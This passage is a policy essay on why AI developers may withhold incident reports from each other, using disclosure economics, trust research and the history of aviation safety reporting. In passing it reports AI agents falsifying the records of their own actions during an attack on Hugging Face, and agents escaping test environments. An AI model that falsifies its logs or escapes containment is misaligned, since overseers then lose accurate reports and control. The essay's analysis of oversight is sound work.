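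Real incidents also differ in how much reporting them harms the developer, and it may report the less harmful ones and hide a very harmful one. If a report normally does it 1 unit of harm, the future of the arrangement is worth 18 units to it. It would report a single incident that did it 10 units of harm only if the chance that others would notice the omission were at least 0.56. It would never report one that did it more than 18 units of harm for the sake of the arrangement alone. A good record on minor incidents is therefore weak evidence of what the developer would do after a disaster.

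In some ways, cooperation is harder to sustain in reality than in the game. A peer can't easily tell whether a developer withheld an incident or had none to report, so it may end the cooperation by mistake. In a larger group, ending all sharing would also punish the members who had reported. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute information should receive it, which confines the punishment to free riders. But this rule cannot work for reports that a developer publishes, and Anthropic got its most useful warning from a public announcement.

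Kolt and colleagues also propose a kind of bond, described in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of their paper by the think tank IAPS. Developers would pay in advance and gradually get the money back as long as they took part in good faith. In the game, when reporting costs 2.5, the later years of cooperation are worth 5 at the start of the next year. If a developer noticed withholding also forfeited a bond of 5 at that point, it would lose twice as much, so the required chance of withholding being noticed would halve to 0.28.

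### Why silence can be safe

In theory, a developer may gain nothing by staying silent, even if nobody punishes silence. The economist Sanford Grossman explained why in 1981. Suppose customers know that ten developers have each had an incident, with severities from 1 to 10, and that any report will be truthful. If nobody reports, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with severities from 1 to 5 do better to report. Customers then assume an average of 8 for those still silent, so the developers with severities 6 and 7 report as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is silent and customers can infer that its incident had a severity of 10.

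Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early, because outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose that four in five developers have had an incident, with severities spread evenly from 0 to 10. Because some silent developers have nothing to report, silence looks better, and developers will disclose incidents only up to severity 5, hiding the worse half. If only one developer in five has had an incident, silence looks better still, and developers will disclose incidents only up to about severity 1, or about a tenth of them.

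The disclosures of 2026 have probably made outsiders more suspicious of silent developers. By Dye's reasoning, this should lead developers to report more. But outsiders still can't easily tell a developer that searched its logs and found nothing from one that never looked.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that they tested Dye's argument on 276 cyberattacks against 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing until someone else found out. Companies dismissed or ignored the remaining 86 as immaterial.

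In the month after news of an attack, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% relative to the market if the company had disclosed it, and by 3.56% if the company had withheld it. The researchers assume that the worst attack a company would still disclose lowers its share price by twice the average fall after disclosure, or 1.44%. Dividing this by 3.56%, they estimate that managers withhold an attack unless investors see at least a 40% chance that there has been one.

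The researchers conclude that companies hide their more severe attacks. The falls in share price are consistent with this, but the direct evidence is weaker. Withheld attacks scored 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, against 4.32 for disclosed ones, and that gap could be due to chance. The companies' own estimates of the damage were about three times as high for withheld attacks, but only 32 of these cases had an estimate. Part of the fall in share price seems to be a penalty for concealment, because the shares of withholding companies fell by roughly a further 2.3% after the researchers allowed for the damage. The study includes only withheld attacks that somebody later exposed, so it can't show what companies hid for good.

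Amir, Levi and Livne suspect that fear of litigation is the real reason companies stay silent about attacks, yet the companies they considered most at risk of litigation were more likely to disclose. They suggest that legal risk also makes hiding an attack more expensive. But they measured legal risk by whether a company was in a high-tech industry, and high-tech companies may just be better at finding attacks. If their explanation is right, it would be better for a law to protect only the companies that report, because protecting the others too could remove a reason to speak up.

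The study also suggests that companies are more likely to disclose when more outsiders are watching them. On average, 14 stock analysts followed each disclosing company and 10 followed each withholding one. Analysts can't see an AI developer's logs, so this pressure may be weaker for AI incidents.

### Staff have to report first

A company can report only what its staff tell its leaders. An engineer who reports an agent's odd behaviour may face blame, extra work or a delayed launch, and gains little if a rival later shares an incident in return. Legal protection for the company doesn't change the engineer's incentives. If staff pass on half of the incidents they see and leaders report half of those, other developers learn of a quarter of the incidents.

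No published account shows that anyone at OpenAI hid the early warnings about its agents. The people who saw the warnings may not have realised they should pass them on, in which case a strong sense of shared purpose among the leaders would not have helped.

Managers can also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies had withheld cyberattacks. There was less of it where state law clearly required companies to report attacks than where disclosure was left to managers' judgement. In the 2018 study, companies that withheld attacks had reported an average of 0.66 weaknesses in their internal controls over financial reporting in the previous five years, against 0.08 for companies that disclosed them. Because these controls concern financial reporting, the difference is only a hint that companies with weak internal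 checks are also worse at disclosing other bad news.

A further difficulty for AI developers is that staff no longer see some of the work, because AI systems do it. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may lose visibility into its own operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its research. Agents can also falsify the record of their own actions, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer who relied on a falsified record could report in good faith and still give the company's leaders a false account.

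## Can a common purpose produce trust without a shared past?

Once a developer's leaders have an accurate account from their staff, they must still decide whether to trust a rival with it. A common purpose gives them one reason to do so, but under most theories of trust they would need other reasons too. Strangers sometimes come to trust one another within days, but they usually have clear roles and a job that ends, whereas AI developers would have to keep reporting to each other for years.

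### What a shared purpose supplies

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. A developer that sends a rival a candid report is vulnerable in this sense. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation, which needs no trust if somebody would punish cheating or if nothing important is at stake. A steady exchange of reports about trivial incidents would therefore be weak evidence that developers trust each other.

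"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposes that a party seems trustworthy if it has ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence at the task, which for incident reporting includes understanding a report and keeping it secure. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting party accepts. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting party in particular, aside from any profit motive.

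A shared purpose doesn't make a rival more competent. It partly establishes the rival's integrity, because developers that want to prevent serious harm share at least one principle, but Mayer and colleagues say integrity also depends on whether a party's actions match its words. A shared purpose doesn't make the rival benevolent. Mayer and colleagues ask whether an employee would tell a capable and honest manager about a mistake, and answer "perhaps not", because a manager with no attachment to the employee may use the information however it most helps the company.

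A rival developer could easily be in that manager's position. If it learned of another company's near miss and sincerely wanted to prevent harm, it might serve the shared purpose by telling a regulator or the public. The more seriously it took that purpose, the less the reporting company could count on its discretion.

Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more once the parties have dealt with each other. If they are right, a new group can start from a shared purpose, but its members will be slow to admit mistakes. Building trust need not take decades, though. In a 14-month field study, *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) found that employees trusted top management more after their company introduced an appraisal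 system they considered more acceptable, because it changed how they saw managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. Fairer treatment of people who report mistakes might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this between competing companies.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons gave more weight to shared purpose. He argued that patients trust doctors, whose knowledge they cannot judge, because the two share values and a goal. But a doctor does not compete with the patient and gains nothing if the patient's condition becomes widely known.

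Hardin (2002) argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship, which gives you your own reason to look after my interests. This kind of trust depends more on an expected future than on a shared past, as in the repeated game between two developers. A shared purpose alone does not meet Hardin's condition, because two developers may both want to prevent harm while one is still happy to see the other lose customers. His account probably leaves out too much, since some people keep a confidence even when they have nothing to gain. But a company can't easily tell whether a rival's staff are such people, or how long they will stay.

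*Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of trust, which Lynne Zucker, who co-wrote the paper, had introduced in 1986. Process-based trust comes from past dealings, characteristic-based trust from similarity, and institution-based trust from institutions such as laws and professional rules. A shared purpose is a kind of similarity, but not a very reliable one, because a company can claim a purpose far more easily than an engineer can fake twenty years in a profession.

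*Trust and Institutions* (Bachmann and Inkpen, 2007) claims that institutions matter most when the parties have little shared past or need to trust each other quickly. Bachmann and Inkpen give the example of a manager sent to a new joint venture, who knows little about the partner's staff but will take more risks with them if the joint venture agreement gives the manager's company legal recourse. They compare such institutions to a third party who vouches for each side to the other. They propose these claims but do not test them. They also cite the sociologist Susan Shapiro, who doubts that codes, standards and statutes can remove the temptation to lie.

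Interviews about large scientific collaborations in space science and geophysics provide some evidence. In *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science*, Zucker and Darby found that groups built more new structures to produce trust when they started with less of it or needed more. They also found some evidence that building these structures led to more valuable science. The scientists in each project presumably shared a purpose, yet many still wanted rules to protect their ideas and data. AI developers have even more to protect, so they would probably need such rules too.

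### Strangers who trust each other quickly

The best case for relying on purpose alone comes from temporary groups. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) argued that people in such groups have to judge quickly whether to trust one another, using whatever information is available. They called the result swift trust. *Swift Trust*, by Blomqvist and Cook, notes that the idea concerns important but finite tasks, which relative strangers often carry out with varying success.

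Members of these groups bring much of their trust from elsewhere. They trust an engineer to do the job because of the role, even if they know nothing else about the person. They may also act as if trust already existed, which encourages others to be trustworthy. If the members come from a small pool, each has a reputation to protect.

Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, found seven possible sources of swift trust in the research literature:

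- clear roles
- professional credentials and memberships
- a general disposition to trust people
- a colleague's reputation
- the prospect of working together again
- actively looking for signs that colleagues are trustworthy
- acting as if they are.

A shared purpose is not on the list. This may be because every project team has one, in which case it can't explain why some teams trust each other more than others.

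The researchers then asked 172 project managers about the early stages of their most recently completed project. Only clear roles and the prospect of working together again were consistently linked to trust in colleagues' ability, integrity and benevolence. Clear roles better predicted trust in ability and integrity, while the prospect of working together again better predicted trust in benevolence. If people admit mistakes mainly to those they consider benevolent, as Mayer and colleagues suggest, expecting to work together again is especially important for candour. The results also mean that swift trust works better among people who expect to meet again.

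The survey's obvious weakness is that managers were recalling the start of a project after it had ended. Those whose project went well may have remembered more early trust and been more willing to work with the same people again. A colleague's reputation was linked only to trust in ability. Credentials and memberships made no clear difference once Kroeger and colleagues accounted for the other factors. That seems to count against Bachmann and Inkpen, who expect institutions to help when people need trust fast, but the survey did not cover legal safeguards.

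Teams whose members live in different countries are a harder test, because the members may never meet. In *Is Anybody Out There?*, Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner (1998) studied 75 such teams of four to six people over eight weeks and found that two weeks of trust-building exercises had a significant effect on the members. In *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999) described teams that shared a project and could communicate only electronically. They concluded that such teams may experience swift trust, but that it is "very fragile and temporal", so the shared project was not enough to make it last.

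Swift trust also probably doesn't simply grow into the more durable kind. Robert and colleagues (2009) argue in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* that trust formed before people interact and trust built through experience arise in fundamentally different ways. Jarvenpaa, Shaw and Staples (2004) studied virtual teams in *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust* and found that, early on, members' trusting beliefs directly improved their view of the team. Later, trust had only an indirect effect, by changing how the team's communication affected members' perceptions.

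Swift trust fits some of what AI developers do after an incident. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, both companies had an urgent task and a clear role in it. The outside investigators who then spent six days at OpenAI also had a defined job and a short stay, though OpenAI kept the right to redact what they published. An Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted in December 2026 describes a more recent case. Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new, so far impractical, attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, and the alarm among cryptographers led to an emergency review group. Its members can presumably base their trust on their profession as well as their common purpose.

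A permanent reporting scheme meets few of these conditions. It has no end date, and each developer sends reports to its competitors and receives reports from them. Members of a project team mainly worry that a colleague will do the job badly, whereas a developer that admits a mistake has to worry that a rival will use the information skilfully.

### What a well-meaning developer would still blur

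Peers also need to be able to believe a report. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and whose preferences differ somewhat from the receiver's. To apply the model here, suppose that an incident's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Peers want to judge it correctly, but the reporting developer wants them to underestimate it by an amount b. The developer doesn't want them to underestimate it by much more, because they would then take too few precautions.

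This developer can't credibly report an exact number. If b is 0.05 and peers believe whatever it reports, it will describe an incident of severity 0.60 as 0.55. Peers will learn to add 0.05, the developer will subtract more to compensate, and peers will no longer be able to judge an incident's severity from the reported number.

Reports in broad categories can still be honest. Suppose peers take "minor", "moderate" and "severe" to mean average severities of 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93, and the developer wants them to believe the severity is 0.55. "Moderate" is 0.15 too high and "minor" is 0.28 too low, so the developer does best by reporting "moderate", which is the truth.

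At the boundary between two categories, the developer must be indifferent between them. The severity it wants peers to believe is then exactly halfway between the averages of the two categories. It follows that each category is 4b narrower than the one below it, and that N categories fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the developer can use at most three. The boundaries between them are at 0.53 and 0.87. The table gives the most informative outcome for several values of b, and its last column shows how much reporting reduces the average squared error in peers' estimates.

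| Bias (b) | Most categories possible | Range of the lowest category | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0 to 0.36 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 96% |

With a bias of 0.25 or more, reports convey nothing about severity. With a smaller bias they can convey quite a lot, but the lowest category is always the widest. At 0.05, peers can tell a severe incident from a moderate one, but not a trivial incident from one halfway up the scale. This makes it harder to learn from near misses, which a developer can easily describe as minor even when they could have been disastrous.

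A shared purpose reduces b, and a small addition to the model shows by how much. Suppose the developer loses k for each unit of severity that peers believe, and s times the square of their error. It then wants them to believe a severity that is too low by

b = k/(2s).

If the penalty for being judged harshly (k) is 0.5 and the weight the developer gives to its peers' accuracy (s) is 1, the bias is 0.25 and reports convey nothing. If the developer cared five times as much about its peers' accuracy, or if the penalty fell by four-fifths, the bias would be 0.05 and reports could distinguish three categories. As long as the penalty is above zero, no amount of shared purpose will remove the bias entirely.

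Crawford and Sobel show that, in the most informative outcome, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. But less informative outcomes are also possible. If peers have stopped believing reports, they learn nothing from them even when their preferences are close to the developer's, and the developer has no reason to word its reports carefully.

Real people may reveal more than this model predicts, because many dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) observes that most earlier models assume either that senders can withhold information but not lie, as in Grossman's argument about unravelling, or that they can say anything. He adds a cost of lying and shows that reports can then carry more information. It is hard to know how far this applies to companies. Laboratory experiments may not settle the question. Kroeger and colleagues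 cite evidence that trust games tend to measure something different from surveys of practitioners.

Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account of the break-in with its own logs, but outsiders can rarely check a report of a near miss. A dislike of lying also gives limited protection against misleading reports, because the lawyers and managers who edit them can call an incident minor, or omit an earlier warning, without writing anything they consider false.

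### Do AI developers really lack a shared past?

The people who run AI companies have more history together than the companies do, so developers are at most partly strangers to one another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines.

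A shared past helps only if it gave people reason to trust each other, and people who leave a company to start a competitor may have learned not to trust their former colleagues. Personal ties also belong to individuals rather than companies. An engineer may happily tell a former colleague about a strange result over dinner, but neither would be free to send the other's employer a full report. If either changes jobs, the companies lose that connection.

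The developers publicly profess some shared purpose. On 30 November 2026, according to Ya Libnan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI or human control of it within hours of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

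Axios concluded that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are building in an unregulated race. That is a journalist's inference, but Amodei's essay gives it some support, since he wrote that only law could ensure universal compliance. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, he was asking for cooperation that does not depend on trust. Still, a company that doubts a competitor will slow down might trust that competitor's security team to keep a warning about a faulty test environment confidential.

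These statements are also weak evidence of purpose because they are easy to make. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. If rivals believe him, the delays are better evidence of integrity, because delaying can put a company behind its competitors.

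The article also cites Axios's earlier reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Staff at the two companies may therefore agree with each other more than with their own employers' plans. That agreement could be the start of a professional community, but it also gives managers a reason to keep tighter control of what staff share outside the company.

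Anthropic's July post, which compared its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's, is more direct evidence of how a rival might treat a candid report. Any developer considering such a report would have to expect that a competitor might use it in the same way. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which has given them some experience of hearing about their failures from a competitor.

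Hardin (2004) observes that in a very small, close society, members sanction free riders themselves, so moral commitment and self-interest both support cooperation. Frontier developers are few enough for this to be possible, but they would also need to learn how the others treat bad news. So far they have learned this mostly from public announcements.

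## How did aviation get people and airlines to report their own errors?

Pilots, airlines and regulators all wanted to prevent crashes long before they had a good way to tell one another about mistakes. In the United States, they began reporting their errors in large numbers only in 1976, when an agency that could not punish them took over collecting the reports.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

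On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the plane crashed 25 nautical miles north-west of the airport. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early to 1,800 feet.

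Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the magazine *Aviation Safety*, the crew discovered the close call after landing and promptly reported it to United's new safety programme. United then warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for passing such details to other airlines.

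The United crew were candid with their employer, which acted on their report. Nothing in these accounts suggests that United wanted to keep the near miss from its competitors. It had no routine way to tell them, and shared purpose did not prompt anyone to improvise one. Even a warning might not have been enough. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the accident investigators, who noted that various organisations had for years seen a problem with the phrase "cleared for the approach".

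### The regulator tries first

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and punishes people who break its rules, started a reporting programme in spring 1975. It invited pilots, controllers and others to report problems to the FAA itself and offered a limited waiver of penalties. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), most aviation organisations opposed the programme and it produced no results.

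Pilots had reasons to be wary. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had run a scheme for reporting near collisions. At first it gave immunity to those who reported, but it withdrew the immunity after about a year. The number of reports then fell sharply, and the scheme collapsed. Aviation groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in a study of near collisions. So although pilots shared both a purpose and a history with the FAA, they had learned from that history to keep quiet.

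The FAA then asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports instead. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA could not fine anyone or suspend a licence, and it wanted the reports for its own research on human error. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA still funds, opened on 15 April 1976.

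Reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over the reporting system, according to testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing cited by Eisenbraun. Billings of NASA reported that the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards in the first quarter. Its designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

Both agencies aimed to prevent accidents, so that aim can't explain the increase. Eisenbraun presents the increase as apparent support for immunity, but the FAA had already offered a waiver in its own programme, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote when he directed ASRS. The change in who received the reports is a better explanation, although other things changed too. Pilots' and controllers' organisations would recommend the new system to their members only after the FAA agreed to keep the names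 of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database. The increase therefore reflects a neutral receiver, stronger anonymity and the support of these organisations, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

NASA's independence also allowed it to publish findings that the FAA disliked. Eisenbraun quotes an editorial describing the FAA as "steaming" over a NASA report that contradicted the agency's projections of near collisions. A receiver that depended on the FAA's approval might have withheld such a finding.

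### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how the system handles a report:

1. **Filing.** Anyone involved in aviation can send a report online or by post. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip at the top of the form.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts read each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the reporter's name still attached. The FAA also receives both.
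3. **Alert.** If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning, without names, to an organisation that can deal with it.
4. **Call-back.** An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. **Removal of identity.** NASA returns the dated strip to the reporter as proof of filing, keeps no copy, deletes identifying details from the report and later destroys the original.
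6. **Database.** Analysts combine reports of the same event, classify the selected ones and put them in a public database.

Reports are confidential but not anonymous at first, so for a short time NASA knows who the reporter is and can call back to ask about anything unclear. In 1979, analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached roughly 70% of those. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

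Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night who received clearance to descend to 3,500 feet. Worried about the mountains, he asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before a controller told him it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he learned that he had been responsible for avoiding the ground. NASA had already received a similar report when it received his, which alone might have looked like one pilot's misunderstanding. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure at Las Vegas.

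NASA's analysts are not allowed to contact other people to check a reporter's story. This protects the reporter, but it means NASA passes on unverified allegations. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a hazard.

Reporters also want to know that someone has read what they sent. In Reynard's time, NASA replied within days with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of its safety newsletter, and analysts sometimes added a personal note. He thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

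### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA gives reporters two protections. It may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it learns about in some other way, if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
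- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

Suppose a pilot accidentally leaves an assigned altitude on 1 June and reports it to NASA on 8 June. A controller also tells the FAA. The FAA cannot obtain the pilot's report, but it can investigate what the controller saw and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. If the pilot produces the dated strip that proves the report was filed, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension. However, the finding stands, so if the pilot makes another such mistake two years later, a prompt report will not prevent a penalty.

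Reynard considered the ban on using reports essential, but could imagine a successful system without the waiver. In 1979, Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA, proposed abolishing the waiver while keeping reporters anonymous. At that time, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond wanted to abolish the waiver because it had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

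Aviation groups objected, and so did the congressman who oversaw the FAA. He pointed out that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. Pilots also doubted that the FAA would respect their anonymity. The head of the largest pilots' union predicted that nobody would report in detail if the FAA could then build a case against them, although Bond's plan would not have given the FAA access to the reports. The two sides settled on the narrower waiver, which covers only people who file their own reports and have a clean record.

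People kept filing reports after the waiver was narrowed. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and it has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. This growth does not prove that people would report without any waiver, because filing has also become easier and some airlines now send NASA copies of reports from their own programmes.

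The reports seem to be candid as well as numerous, though people did not always report their own errors. According to Reynard, people described human errors in more than 70% of the 297,000 reports NASA had received by about 1995. Bond claimed in 1979 that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error.

### A committee inside the airline

NASA can warn the industry, but an airline is better placed to retrain a crew or rewrite a checklist. American Airlines therefore set up its own programme in 1994, and the FAA later encouraged other companies to do the same. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a committee made up of a company manager, an employee representative (usually from the union) and an FAA inspector. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had set up nearly 170 of these programmes.

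Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do about it. Consensus means that every member can accept the decision, even if some don't think it is the best one. If members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report. The FAA takes no enforcement action over accepted reports, but the employee may have to complete training or counselling, which stays out of their personnel file. An employee who refuses the training loses the protection. The committee can also recommend changes to the airline's procedures. If the airline declines, the reason goes on record.

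This arrangement includes the regulator again, which is surprising after the failure of 1975, but this time the union also takes part and can object before anyone faces a penalty. Ganter, Dean and Cloer watched American's committee in 1999 for *Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions* (2000). The union member sometimes defended a pilot against what he saw as unfair blame, and the FAA member sometimes thought a rule was clear when the others found it ambiguous. When they had settled a case, all three tore the report out of their binders and threw it on a pile for shredding.

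Ganter and colleagues concluded that the committee's members reached agreement through shared values and side conversations that built trust. The study is some of the best evidence that a common purpose helps, although it covers one committee and the FAA sponsored it. The members also met every week, which gave them many chances to see how the others handled bad news.

### Who decides what was reckless?

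These programmes follow a principle known in aviation as "just culture", which holds that employees should usually escape punishment for honest mistakes, but not for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), the UN's aviation body, ICAO, accepts that punishment does little for safety but says someone must still define the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

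It is easy to tell an honest mistake, such as mishearing an altitude, from misconduct such as flying drunk. It is harder to judge a crew that skips a check because everyone at the airline does so when a flight is late. The committees exclude reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, but this rule does not settle such cases.

According to NBC DFW, the pilots' union at American Airlines accused the airline of using its error-reporting programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, and refused to accept any process that labelled pilots as reckless. The programme lapsed in late 2008, as did those for pilots at Comair and US Airways. Delta's had stopped in 2006. In each case, the airline and the union disagreed about whether the airline treated pilots fairly when they reported errors, but both said they supported the programme and wanted it back.

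These lapses are strong evidence against relying on shared purpose. A shared past did not protect American's programme either, although it had been running for 14 years and other airlines had copied it. In an editorial, AeroSafety World (2008) expressed disbelief that the company that had invented ASAP could lose it, and described how badly relations between managers and staff had deteriorated. A dispute about pay or discipline elsewhere in a company evidently can damage trust in its reporting scheme.

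The programmes were also easy to end, because each needed renewal every two years and the airline, the union or the FAA could refuse. A safety manager at American thought the problems would probably not have arisen without the renewal rule. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal, because "with new people, new trust needs to be developed". In January 2009, Delta and its pilots agreed to restore their programme, and American's returned two months later (Flight Safety Foundation, *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP*, 2009). The FAA now treats all programmes as continuing, with a review every two years. Under a 2018 law quoted in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, the committee must start by presuming that a report qualifies.

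Another weakness was that the airline, the union and the FAA could promise one another to keep reports confidential, but those promises did not bind anyone suing the airline. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. A federal judge later upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, ruling that Congress could have made them confidential but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent group that campaigns for legal protection, estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The figure is an advocate's guess, but it was reasonable to fear that people would report less.

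AI developers would face the question of recklessness too. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alarm. Some people might call that an honest misjudgement, while others might call it reckless. If a reporting scheme for developers protected only honest mistakes, someone all the developers trusted would have to decide which it was.

### When the airline is the one that erred

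Most of those who report to NASA are individuals with a licence or a job to protect. In February 2026, pilots filed 69% of the 8,846 reports. Proposals for similar bodies in AI draw on this system (the SAFE proposal cites it), but a company has different reasons to keep quiet. It has to consider how customers, shareholders and opponents in court might use what it discloses, and the FAA's waiver doesn't protect it from them.

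Airlines report their own violations directly to the FAA under a separate scheme, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA forgoes enforcement if the airline found the violation itself, disclosed it and promptly fixed the cause. All the industry representatives and regulators interviewed for an independent review in 2008 supported this and the other voluntary programmes. Companies will therefore report violations even to a regulator that can punish them, if the terms are good enough. But this arrangement works because the FAA can punish an airline that stays silent and may well find the violation during an inspection. A regulator with few penalties to impose on AI developers would have little to offer them in exchange for reporting.

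The closest parallel to rival developers sharing information is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, in which competing airlines pool safety data. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data, so the airlines don't have to trust one another with it. The airlines contribute reports from their ASAPs and data from aircraft recorders, which capture an error whether or not the crew admits it. Each airline can compare its own record with the others' combined record but can't look up a particular competitor's. FAA and industry representatives jointly decide what MITRE studies, and the FAA may not use the pooled data to punish airlines or their staff.

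It would be harder to hide a company's identity in this way among AI developers, because there are so few of them. Suppose two developers pool the number of times their agents escaped a test environment, and each sees only the average. A developer with 4 escapes that sees an average of 6 knows its rival had 8. With three developers and the same average, it knows the other two had 14 between them. With dozens of airlines, the same subtraction reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

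Rival airlines can also learn a lot from each other's incidents, because they fly similar aircraft into the same airports and their crews face many of the same hazards. AI developers share some hazards, such as those in test environments from the same supplier, but may find it harder to tell which of a rival's failures could happen to them.

### Reports are not measurements

The number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39% that presumably happened more because the pandemic reduced air traffic than because flying became safer. When the number rose again in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more incidents would also have produced more reports.

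The number of reports also depends on which schemes are open to each group. Controllers filed 44.5% of the reports in a 1979 analysis, but only 3% in February 2026. They now have their own programme, which brought in far more reports from controllers than before, according to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012). NASA's staff, who received copies, also found them more candid and detailed. So a neutral receiver does not always get the fullest account.

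A reporting scheme also needs people to read the reports. When Linda Connell directed ASRS, she told InvestigateWest that the program's funding had been flat since 1997 despite record numbers of reports. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but they could fully process only 20%. The rest still counted towards the totals and could trigger an alert, but nobody called the reporter back or put the details in the public database.

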